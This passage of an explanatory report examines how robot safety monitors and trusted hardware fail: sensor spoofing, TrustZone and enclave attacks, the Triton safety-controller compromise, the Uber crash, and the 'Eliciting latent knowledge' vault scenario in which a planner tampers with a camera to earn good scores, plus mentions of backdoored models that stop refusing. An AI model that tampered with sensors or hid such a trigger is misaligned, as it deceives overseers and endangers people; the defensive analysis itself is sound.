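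This only works if the readings stay separate, as with the bumper sensor and the camera. In vehicles that merge them, one sensor may count for far more than the others. *SoK* (2025), an overview of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision if, among other conditions, the lidar dominates the merged result. Sato and colleagues consider merging helpful but far from sufficient as a defence. Researchers have also found ways to attack cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

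For the rover, a laser range sensor would complement the ultrasonic one reasonably well. Ultrasound reflects from a glass door that a laser beam may pass through, while the laser detects soft foam that absorbs sound. With only two sensors, though, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong.

### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

Control theory has an exact answer for an idealised case. Let $x(k)$ be the state of a system at step $k$, and let $y(k)$ be the list of its sensor readings:

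$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k) + a(k)$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The attack $a(k)$ is zero except for at most $s$ sensors, whose readings the attacker can set freely. A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to determine its state. According to *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021), the true state can be recovered with certainty if and only if the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

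The factor of two arises because the attacker can make the false readings agree with each other. Suppose the pallet could be at 0.9 or 9 metres, and only $2s$ of the sensors give different readings for the two distances. The attacker takes over $s$ of them and makes them report 9 metres, while the other $s$ report 0.9. The remaining sensors' readings fit both distances, so the system cannot determine which half is compromised.

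*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) explains that no method can guarantee the right answer once half or more of the sensors are under attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can succeed even then if certain conditions hold. The two results are probably compatible, because the older one covers every possible attack, including those in which all the compromised sensors give consistent false readings, which are harder to detect than contradictory ones.

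Three range sensors on the rover's bumper satisfy the condition for tolerating one false sensor, because any one of them can measure the distance without the other two. The monitor can take the median, the middle value. If the readings are 0.90, 0.92 and 9.00 metres, the median is 0.92, while the average would be 3.61. If the false reading is 0.10 instead, the median is 0.90. Whatever the false sensor reports, the median stays within the range of the other two readings.

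The kind of sensor matters as well as the number. Suppose the rover has two range sensors and a wheel-speed sensor. Without the range sensors, the monitor would know how fast the rover was moving but not how far away the pallet was. The system therefore fails the condition, and the monitor cannot tolerate even one false range sensor.

The exact result assumes no noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) deals with the realistic case, where a small falsification can look like ordinary measurement error. For a single distance, the median still works well. If uncompromised sensors can be off by up to 0.1 metres, one compromised sensor can't push the median off by more than that, and the braking limit already allows for an error of this size.

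The median fails when two of the three sensors share a weakness. Suppose two are ultrasonic and the third uses a laser. A pallet wrapped in soft foam absorbs the ultrasound, and the readings become 9.00, 8.90 and 0.91 metres. The median is 8.90 metres, so the rover drives into the pallet. Adding two more ultrasonic sensors would make this worse, because four of the five readings would be false. The number $s$ must therefore be at least the number of sensors that a single cause can mislead at once. Three sensors tolerate one such cause only if each fails for different reasons, and thick fog or a determined attacker may still affect more than one.

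### When the sensors disagree

The monitor could avoid that collision by always using the shortest of the three distances. In the table, the first two sensors are ultrasonic and the third is the laser:

| Situation | True distance | Readings | Shortest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports too much space | 0.9 m | 9.00, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.91 m | 0.92 m |
| Foam hides the pallet from both ultrasonic sensors | 0.9 m | 9.00, 8.90, 0.91 | 0.91 m | 8.90 m |
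| Attacker creates a ghost object for one sensor | 9 m | 0.30, 9.02, 8.98 | 0.30 m | 8.98 m |

Using the shortest reading prevents a collision in the first two cases, but in the third it lets anyone who can deceive one sensor stop the rover at will, as the ghost wall stopped the self-driving vehicle. Adding sensors gives the attacker more targets and causes more accidental stops. Using the median filters out the ghost, but it also filters out the laser's reading when only the laser is right.

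Automatic checks sometimes reject accurate readings. Communications of the ACM reports that NOAA, the US weather agency, wrongly excluded readings from a temperature sensor in Alaska because an algorithm had flagged them as anomalies. The surprise test described earlier could likewise reject accurate camera images.

Whether a needless stop is worse than a missed obstacle depends on the machine. In a warehouse, anyone can already stop a rover by standing in front of it, so faking an obstacle gives an attacker little extra power, except to stop rovers unseen or many at once. Acting on the shortest distance reading is therefore sensible there. On a motorway, where needless braking is dangerous, a single false reading shouldn't be enough to trigger a stop.

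A builder can soften the dilemma by making the response depend on how many sensors agree. If two report an object within braking distance, the rover stops. If only one does, the monitor limits the speed to 0.5 metres per second. An attacker who fakes an object on one sensor could then slow the rover's trip down a 30-metre aisle from 15 seconds to a minute, but couldn't block it. If the lone sensor was right, the rover would still hit the pallet, though with a sixteenth of the energy it would have at 2 metres per second. Sato and colleagues also suggest slowing down when the sensor readings are in doubt, as human drivers should.

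The rule that locks the rover after three overrides in an hour needs the same care. An attacker who can fake an obstacle could trigger three stops in a minute, leaving the rover locked in the aisle until someone arrived with the key. When the laser and ultrasonic sensors disagree, the monitor could leave the stop out of the count and alert staff to inspect the sensors.

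## What if the trusted hardware is broken into, misconfigured or switched off?

The rover's protected processor can overrule the rest of the machine, so a fault in it can do more harm than a fault in the world model. Engineers call such hardware "trusted" because they rely on it, whether or not anyone has shown that it is reliable. On the rover, the word covers at least seven assumptions:

- The chip's design has no flaw that lets ordinary software interfere with the protected part.
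- The chip on the board is the one the builder ordered, and nobody altered it on the way.
- The signing keys are secret, and the device signs only genuine readings.
- The protected code is correct, and so are the settings that reserve hardware for it.
- Updates come from the builder and don't introduce new flaws.
- Nobody with tools can get at the electronics.
- The check is switched on.

All seven have failed somewhere, though some of the failures happened only in a laboratory.

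### Faults in the chip's design

Many protected environments run on the same processor as the software they are supposed to be protected from. *SMARM+* (2026) explains that on ARM microcontrollers with TrustZone, the secure and non-secure worlds run on the same core and share its interrupts. The two worlds share more on larger ARM processors.

*Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems* (Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reviews several attacks that exploit hardware shared by ordinary and protected programs. Both kinds of program use the same cache, a small, fast memory, and their competition for space in it can reveal what a protected program is doing. They also share a branch predictor, a circuit that predicts which instruction comes next. Researchers used it to recover a complete 256-bit private key from Qualcomm's protected key store.

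In another attack, CLKSCREW, malicious software in the ordinary world pushed the chip's clock frequency and voltage past their recommended limits until the protected side made calculation errors. These errors exposed keys and defeated a check on signed code. The rover's monitor has few secrets to leak, but an error while it checks a command could let a dangerous one through.

A separate chip avoids most of these problems at the cost of a second processor, more wiring and more parts that can break. It can still share other weaknesses with the main computer:

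| Fault | Protected region of the main chip | Separate chip |
|---|---|---|
| Malware observes shared caches | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Malware changes the main chip's clock or voltage | Exposed unless hardware limits the settings | Not exposed if it has its own clock and regulator |
| Wrong settings leave the motor port open to ordinary software | Exposed | Exposed only if the main computer also has a line to the motors |
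| The battery voltage drops | Exposed | Exposed unless it has its own supply |
| Someone steals the builder's update key | Exposed | Exposed if both chips accept that key |
| A technician connects an infected laptop | Exposed | Exposed |

A separate chip is probably worth the money for the warehouse rover, because the monitor's task is small enough for a cheap processor. A drone that has to keep its motion sensors, GPS and flight controller on the protected side would need a more powerful second chip, which adds weight and cost.

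Separate chips also have flaws. Cerdeira and colleagues list publicly known exploits for trusted platform modules and Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor in Intel computers.

### Counterfeit and substituted parts

In 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. One suspect part was in an ice-detection module for the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft. Counterfeiters usually want to sell an old or inferior part as a new one, so such parts are a reliability problem more often than a deliberate attack. A recycled chip in the rover's bumper sensor might pass a factory test and then fail in the cold store.

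Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list other supply-chain problems, including cloned designs and overproduction, where a factory makes more chips than the customer ordered. Deliberate changes to a circuit are harder to find. Cerdeira and colleagues cite a study of chips that combine a processor with reconfigurable logic, in which small malicious changes to the logic enabled six different attacks on TrustZone. Lerner's guard and Noori and Shepherd's sensor circuit, both described earlier, use reconfigurable logic, so their builders would need to protect the file that configures it as carefully as the monitor's code.

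Registering each chip's key when it arrives makes the chip harder to swap later, because a replacement will not have the registered key. Registration can't help if someone swapped the chip before the builder registered it.

### Keys and signing logic

In 2011, the security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the key Nikon cameras used to sign photographs. In a notice reproduced in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory*, Nikon acknowledged reports that its image authentication software could pass altered images as unchanged.

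Nikon's next system could be defeated without stealing a key. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera that attached a signed record of each photo's origin, following the C2PA standard, to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). About a week later, camera owner Adam Horshack showed that the camera could sign a photo it should have rejected. Its multiple-exposure function could merge an unsigned image into a new file, and the result passed the authenticity check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

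The signature was mathematically valid, but part of the image it covered had not come from the camera's sensor at that moment. A range sensor could have the same flaw if, for example, a calibration function sent a stored distance through the normal signing circuit. This is another reason to include the sensor's settings in the signed message and to remove functions the rover never uses.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and then invalidated the certificates it had issued. Photographers who had used the service honestly could no longer use its signatures to prove where their images came from. The invalidation may not have reached every program that checks such images. Heise online's column *Photo news* says the C2PA system probably had no way to recall certificates everywhere at once.

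A rover builder has fewer programs to update, because each sensor reports to one monitor. But if a type of sensor is flawed, the builder may have to either keep accepting its signatures or withdraw its keys, which would stop every rover that carries it. A second range sensor of a different make would let the rovers continue at reduced speed while staff replaced the first.

### Errors in the protected code

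The protected program may have flaws even if the chip and keys are sound. Cerdeira and colleagues collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018 on TrustZone systems, mainly those from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. Of these reports, 124 came from the public CVE database of software vulnerabilities. They rated 53 of the 124 flaws (43%) as critical, which normally means that an attacker could completely compromise the protected side, the ordinary side or both.

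Linux had 1,647 entries in the same period, but it is far larger. Only about 15% of its entries were critical. Part of that difference in severity may come from the scoring, since a bug in highly privileged code can do more damage than the same bug elsewhere. Qualcomm accounted for 92 of the 124 entries, but Cerdeira and colleagues warn that this may only be because Qualcomm reported its flaws more diligently.

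Most of the flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. About 61% of the bugs the study classified were failures to check inputs or outputs properly in trusted applications or in the protected kernel, the core program that manages them. One function in Huawei's system didn't check its inputs, so an attacker who could call it could overwrite memory in either the normal or the secure world. On Qualcomm's system, researchers combined several flaws to take over the protected kernel from an unprivileged Android application.

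Protected software can also endanger the ordinary operating system. Qualcomm's system let any trusted application access the ordinary operating system's memory, so a flaw in a video copy-protection program gave attackers control of Android. A rover with a similar design might be easier to hijack than one with no protected software.

These products were mostly phones, and manufacturers have had years to fix the flaws, but *PDRIMA* (2025) describes TrustZone devices as still vulnerable to attacks at start-up and while running. *MATEE* (2026) proposes a defence against semantic gap flaws, in which protected code accepts a memory address from the ordinary side without enough information to tell whether the caller may use it. *KingsGuard* (2026) tests another defence by running copies of real attacks on a simulated processor. None of this work shows how common such flaws are in current products.

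Configuration errors were much rarer in the older study. Only eight of the reports concerned peripherals, including the shared sensor bus mentioned earlier, but this kind of mistake could be especially serious for the rover. If the builder forgets to reserve the motor port for the protected side, the main computer can drive the wheels even if the monitor code is perfect. The builder can check for this mistake by lifting the wheels off the ground and having the main computer try to write directly to the motors. The rover passes only if the hardware blocks the write.

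### How much should the protected part do?

A small program is easier to check than a large one. Cerdeira and colleagues reported that Linaro's protected system had about 210,000 lines of code, while the seL4 kernel, whose developers proved mathematically that it meets its specification, had about 19,000. Qualcomm's core program took up 1.61 megabytes, and its trusted applications added another 2.71. The rover's braking limit needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and a monitor built around it might fit in a few hundred lines if it runs directly on its own processor.

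The wheel-speed sensor, the thermometer, the second type of range sensor and the rules for handing back control each cover a gap, but they also add monitor code that could contain a mistake. Any way to receive updates would also add code. If the builder uses only the range sensor and the brake, the code will be very easy to check, but the rover will depend on an assumed top speed and a sensor that reads wrong in the cold.

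A high security rating for a small part of a system can also mislead people about the whole. DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, give the example of Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY, an operating system kernel that received a security rating of EAL 6+, near the top of a seven-level scale. The evaluation did not include device drivers, applications or hardware. A robot needs all of these, so the rating covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

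It therefore makes sense to keep the code that can release the brake as small as possible. A separate program could record events, communicate with the warehouse network and recommend a lower speed. If that program failed or came under attack, it could slow or stop the rover, but it could not make the monitor accept a command that the braking limit forbids.

### Updates

Someone will eventually find a mistake in the monitor, and the builder will want to fix it without visiting every warehouse. But an attacker could try to use the same update mechanism to install their own code. To guard against this, the chip usually checks an update's signature before accepting it.

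That check has failed in practice. On one Amlogic chip, an attacker could bypass the protected start-up because the start-up process confirmed only that the software image was undamaged, not who had signed it. On Qualcomm and Trustonic systems, researchers reloaded an old version of a trusted application after the supplier had repaired a flaw in it, and the system accepted the old version because its signature was still valid. Cerdeira and colleagues also note that attackers can study a published repair to find the mistake it corrects, which puts devices without the update at greater risk.

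A version counter prevents the return of old code. The chip stores the lowest acceptable version number, $v_{\min}$, in memory that can only count upwards, and accepts a file only if

$$\text{signature valid} \quad \text{and} \quad v_{\text{file}} \ge v_{\min}$$

After installing version 7, the rover raises $v_{\min}$ to 7 and will never accept version 6 again, even if version 7 turns out to brake too late on wet floors and the builder wants to go back. One compromise is to leave $v_{\min}$ at 6 for a week of supervised driving and raise it only if nothing goes wrong, although an attacker could reinstall the flawed version 6 during that week.

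Updates can't fix some flaws, such as those in a processor's first instructions, which are usually stored in read-only memory. Requiring physical access for every change, as Lerner's guard does, stops attackers from changing the program remotely, but a company with 500 rovers would have to send a technician to each one. This may well be acceptable for a program of a few hundred lines that changes perhaps once a year.

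### Triton

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers of a refinery in the Middle East through the normal route for loading new code. These controllers have the same role in the plant as the protected processor has in the rover. They are separate from the computers that run the process, read their own sensors, and shut the process down when, for instance, a pressure passes its limit.

The refinery used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. The attackers gained access to an engineering workstation that could program the controllers, then used malware called Triton to put their own code on them. The FBI and other US agencies said in a joint advisory in March 2022 that the refinery shut down for several days. A US indictment made public that month charges an employee of a Russian research institute and alleges that the attack caused two emergency shutdowns.

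The shutdowns seem to have been a mistake by the attackers. The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated, reported that the controllers stopped the process after the application code in their redundant processors failed a comparison check. According to the indictment, the malware was meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. If it had succeeded, the refinery might have kept running without a working safety system until the next dangerous pressure rise.

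The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming. Schneider Electric said the switch had been left in the "program" position, which allowed new code to be loaded. A switch like this costs little and can stop a remote attacker, but only if somebody turns it back after maintenance.

The Triton attack shows that separate hardware isn't enough to protect a safety controller. The refinery's safety controllers shared no processor with its process controllers, but the attackers could still reach them through the computer used to maintain them. The rover's builder could repeat this mistake by leaving the protected processor's maintenance port connected to the warehouse network. A physical switch that both enables the port and cuts power to the motors would be safer, because staff would have to disable the port to put the rover back to work.

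The case also supports stopping when something doesn't match. The controllers detected a disagreement between redundant copies and moved to a safe state, so they could protect the plant without identifying malware. The rover's monitor should also move to a safe state when a signature or a reading is missing.

### Physical access

Protected hardware in servers is supposed to keep data safe even from the people who run the computer. In 2025, several groups showed that this protection fails against someone who can open the case. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its socket and recorded the encrypted data. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always looked the same once encrypted, and they used the repeated patterns to recover secrets.

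Researchers extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation from a system with an official status of fully up to date. Anyone with those keys can falsely certify that a program ran inside protected hardware. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, but protected hardware is meant to remain secure even then.

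A related attack, Battering RAM, used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It also defeated the firmware defences that manufacturers had added after the team's earlier BadRAM attack, according to the abstract of a talk at TU Graz, *Past the Perimeter* (2026). The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has told them that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

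Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD plans no countermeasure. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that this hardware is supposed to address. Intel says that customers should understand how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected, but a customer who rents a server can't see who has access to the room.

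These results concern server processors with removable memory modules. A small microcontroller on the rover would keep its program and data in on-chip memory, so an attacker would have no memory socket to tap. But a robot with a larger TrustZone processor and external memory may be easier to attack than a server. As Cerdeira and colleagues point out, TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, so an attacker might be able to read the external memory without breaking encryption.

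Server attacks can still affect a rover indirectly. Suppose a supplier attests that it trained a world model in protected hardware, using only approved data. Someone with a stolen attestation key could make the same statement about a poisoned model.

Embedded chips have physical weaknesses too. SecurityBrief UK reports that researchers at Ledger connected a phone with a MediaTek processor to a laptop and broke its basic security in 45 seconds, without starting Android, then recovered its PIN and decrypted its storage. The flaw was in the start-up software, which runs before Android. Ledger sells hardware for storing cryptocurrency keys, so it has a commercial interest in showing that phones are unsafe for storing them.

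Dedicated security chips are harder to attack but not immune. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) describes three versions of a Microchip security chip. One precisely aimed laser fault defeated the first version, and the second required two. The third had new countermeasures, but Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities in it. All three versions used the same silicon with different built-in code, and all had the same weak point, the memory that stores data.

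An attacker with tools and a few minutes alone with a rover could cut its brake line, so they wouldn't need a laser to extract its key. Physical attacks on keys are more worrying when many machines share one key. If all 500 rovers sign their readings with the same key, someone could buy one second-hand, extract the key in a workshop and forge readings for the other 499, provided that the readings pass through a computer or network the attacker can reach. If each sensor had its own key, the same work would compromise only one rover.

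### A check that was switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking system was independent of Uber's software. It was active when a person drove, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the test computer was in control.

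The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its final report in 2019. Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, to avoid reacting abruptly to false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene but had been looking at a phone.

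Uber disabled Volvo's system for technical reasons. Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake controller also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. These problems are ordinary when a builder adds an independent check to an existing machine, and Uber could have solved them before the tests. After the crash, it changed the design so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed active while Uber's computer was driving.

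Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, and a simulation can't show exactly what would have happened on the road, but the results suggest that the disabled check would probably have saved her life. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

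Attestation might not have revealed the problem, because a signed statement about the code in Volvo's braking system could have been correct while the system was inactive. Similarly, if a technician sets the rover monitor's braking limit to zero metres to stop a series of false alarms, the approved program will keep running and sending its "still running" signal, but it will never brake in time. A signed statement about the monitor therefore also has to cover its settings and whether it can currently command the brakes.

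Driving without the check should also be inconvenient. If the motors receive power only while the monitor is active, switching the monitor off immobilises the rover. Staff still need to move a rover whose bumper sensor has failed, so the builder could add a maintenance mode that requires a key, ends after ten minutes and limits the speed to 0.3 metres per second. At that speed, with the braking figures used earlier, the rover could stop within about 8 centimetres after a person commands it to.

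A test before each shift would find many of the remaining faults. A person could set the main computer to ignore a cardboard box and keep driving the rover slowly towards it. If the rover still stops in time, the sensor, the monitor with its current settings, and the brakes all worked together.

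## Which errors of a world model can no sensor check catch?

If the rover's bumper sensor is accurate, its protected processor is intact and the check is switched on, the rover will stop for the pallet. It could still carry a flask of acid to the staff canteen, because no distance reading rules that out.

The errors that no sensor check can catch fall into four groups. The first involves quantities that no sensor measures, such as the temperature inside a bin. The second depends on what an object is, since a range sensor can give the same reading, 0.9 metres, for a child and a cardboard box. The third involves a series of steps that can do harm even though each step is safe by itself. The fourth involves outcomes that appear in a sensor reading only when it is too late to prevent them.

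### Quantities that no sensor measures

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when a world model has no measurement of the quantity that determines safety. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. One version of the arm's learned safety filter used an ordinary camera, and the other also used a thermal camera. In 20 trials, the version with the thermal camera always lifted the pan in time, while the version without it failed 85% of the time.

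A builder could easily overlook this gap. From ordinary images, a simple classifier labelled the wax as safe or overheated with 87% accuracy, which sounds respectable. But most of the recorded moments were safe, so a classifier could score well while missing many of the dangerous ones. Kim and colleagues propose a better measure:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}$$

$Y$ is whether the state is safe, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before any observation, and $I(Y;X)$ is how much of that uncertainty the observation $X$ removes. The estimated ratio $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$ was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the thermal one. A builder can run the same comparison before choosing which sensor to buy.

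The thermal camera fed the world model directly, so it improved the model's information but was not an independent check. A thermometer wired to a protected processor could be one. However, builders can add sensors only for hazards someone has thought of.

A machine may detect a hazard but lack the measurement it needs to judge the danger. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that an empty car had done this in April on a road with a 40 mph limit. A distance check like the rover's would probably not have helped, because floodwater lies flat on the road and a range reading does not give its depth.

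### The guarded vault

A planner can make this problem worse by searching for actions that produce good readings. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

The system's learned model predicts what the camera will show next, given the images so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system searches for the action sequence whose predicted video the second model scores highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people have to rely on the predicted video.

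The search may find a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but it may also find one that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that tampers with the camera to keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. All three plans produce the same video, so they get the same score.

Comparing the model with the camera doesn't reveal the problem. The model predicted that the camera would show a diamond, and it does, so the residual is zero. Unlike in the fireball game described earlier, where the controller exploited false predictions, the prediction in the vault is correct. The mistake is to treat the video as proof that the diamond is there.

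Protected hardware rules out some of these plans:

| What the plan changes | Example | Does protected hardware help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data after digitisation | Old video replaces the live video | Yes, a signature and a fresh challenge expose it |
| The sensor's settings | The camera switches to a test image | Yes, if the signature covers the settings |
| What reaches the sensor | Somebody puts a photograph in front of the lens | No, the camera signs a genuine image of the photograph |
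| The object itself | A glass copy replaces the diamond | No, the camera signs a genuine image of the copy |

Hardware therefore protects against altered data but not an altered scene. This could also happen in the warehouse without an attacker or a very capable model. Suppose a rover has to clear a loading bay, and a signed range sensor on the wall measures its success. The planner might have the rover push a pallet half a metre sideways, out of the sensor's beam. The sensor would then correctly report 6 metres of clear space while the pallet still blocked the bay.

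A second sensor would solve the problem in the loading bay, and Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent sensors is sensible. They don't want to depend on those sensors, because a more capable system might find plans that deceive all of them. They would also prefer that people not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

An alternative is to get the information from the model. To predict the video correctly after the camera has been tampered with, the model must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training an extra output, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the model represents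 about the room, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give different answers only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy that depends only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not show that dishonest reporters are likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a research approach to distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to.

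Any planner scored on a sensor reading has some incentive to improve the reading without doing the job. The vault is a thought experiment, though, and a warehouse rover's planner has far fewer ways to tamper with its surroundings.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A machine can also be dangerous with clear space all around it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The NTSB says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. In January 2026, the Austin school district counted about two dozen cases of Waymo cars failing to slow or stop fully for its buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

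Waymo said that none of these cases involved a collision, so a collision check might not have triggered. The danger is that a child may step out from behind the bus, and following the rule requires recognising the bus and its signals.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for hazards of this kind by pairing each unsafe task with safe ones that use the same skill and surroundings and similar movements. In one pair, a robot arm places a power bank on a tray or on a stove. If the arm can do the safe task but doesn't do the unsafe one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the difference.

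The benchmark contains 51 risky tasks in seven categories. Chen and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models on ten pairs, after training them only on recordings of the safe tasks. They measured how often each arm completed a task and how often it reached a "commit" stage, just before the harm becomes hard to prevent. They also tried adding recordings in which the arm receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then withdraws. The table gives averages for the two models they tested both ways, VLA-Adapter and π0:

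| Model | Training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks that reached the commit stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, simulated | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, simulated | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π0, real arm | Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% | – |
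| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | – |

Without the refusal recordings, the models did the unsafe tasks almost as often as the safe ones. In one group of tasks, the real arm completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the unsafe ones, in which a mannequin stood in for a baby. The commit figures show that many unsafe attempts failed only near the end.

These models choose actions directly, so the results don't measure how well a world model predicts danger. They are more informative about sensor checks. A monitor that measured only distance, speed and force would get similar readings from both tasks in a pair, so it would have to allow both or block both. Chen and colleagues did not test such a monitor, but this follows from how they matched the tasks.

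Refusal training worked very well on these tasks and reduced performance only slightly. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object and handing it a dangerous one. But the refusals are part of the model itself, so they are not an independent check. A supplier who can hide a backdoor in a model might also be able to make it stop refusing when the trigger appears.

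### Safe steps that add up to harm

Liu and colleagues argue that a sequence of steps can be unsafe even if every step passes a safety check. An attack on the planner's ranking, like those described earlier, could therefore raise the rank of a harmful sequence in which each step looks normal.

This argument doesn't apply to everything the rover's monitor checks. If the assumptions behind the Simplex rule hold, no series of accepted commands, however long, can end with the rover hitting a stationary pallet.

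The argument does apply to harm that the safe envelope leaves out. Suppose the rover takes a leaking bottle of bleach to a shelf, and an hour later puts a leaking bottle of acid cleaner beside it. The distance ahead stays safe throughout and neither delivery is dangerous by itself, but the two liquids can react and release chlorine gas.

Sometimes a monitor can catch such a sequence by keeping a running total. A syringe pump might allow up to 3 millilitres per dose, so 12 doses of 2 millilitres would all pass. If the monitor also enforces a limit of 10 millilitres an hour,

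$$\sum_{i\ \text{in the last hour}} u_i \le 10,$$

where $u_i$ is the size of each dose, it will block the sixth dose. This takes a few extra lines of code and a protected record of past doses. The bleach and the acid are harder, because the monitor would have to identify what is in each bottle as well as remember where the rover put it.

### Outcomes that come too late

An override works only if a reading changes early enough for the machine to respond. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm tipped an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill very accurately, but only after rice had landed on the plate.

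The team ran 50 trials with a full bottle. The camera-only world model had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A second model, which also used a touch sensor on the gripper, made this mistake only once. The touch sensor helped because it gave evidence that the bottle was full before the arm tipped it.

A builder should therefore look for an earlier measurement, though sometimes there isn't one. If the rover delivers the wrong grade of bolt to an assembly line, the first measurable sign may be a broken machine months later. Liu and colleagues describe another delayed effect: a robot stores the results of an attack as ordinary experience and later learns from them. The original action might have caused no damage a monitor could detect.

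The check can also take too long. The survey of robot-model safety by Li and colleagues warns that a safety measure can make the right decision and still be useless if it adds too much delay. Delay is a minor concern when the check only compares two numbers, but a serious one when a large model has to interpret a scene.

### How many harms can a sensor measure?

A supporter of sensor checks could reply that many of the worst physical accidents involve quantities that are easy to measure, such as distance and speed in a collision or pressure in a burst tank. A protected sensor and a simple limit can prevent many of these accidents without identifying what is in the tank or in front of the rover.

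This reply is strong when one response is safe for every object. The rover can stop for both a child and a cardboard box, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. FEARL's indoor safety rules work this way and use only lidar distances.

The reply is weaker when the machine is supposed to touch or move things. A rough sorting of HazardArena's 51 tasks suggests the limits. Twenty involve electrical or fire hazards, where a sensor could often measure current or temperature, though perhaps not early enough. Another 11 involve chemicals, and a gas detector might react only after they had mixed. Five involve injury to people, where a force limit would help with a hard push but not with handing a knife to a baby. The other 15, which involve privacy, property and contaminated food, have no obvious quantity to measure. These numbers reflect the choices of the benchmark's designers and don't show how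 common each kind of accident is.

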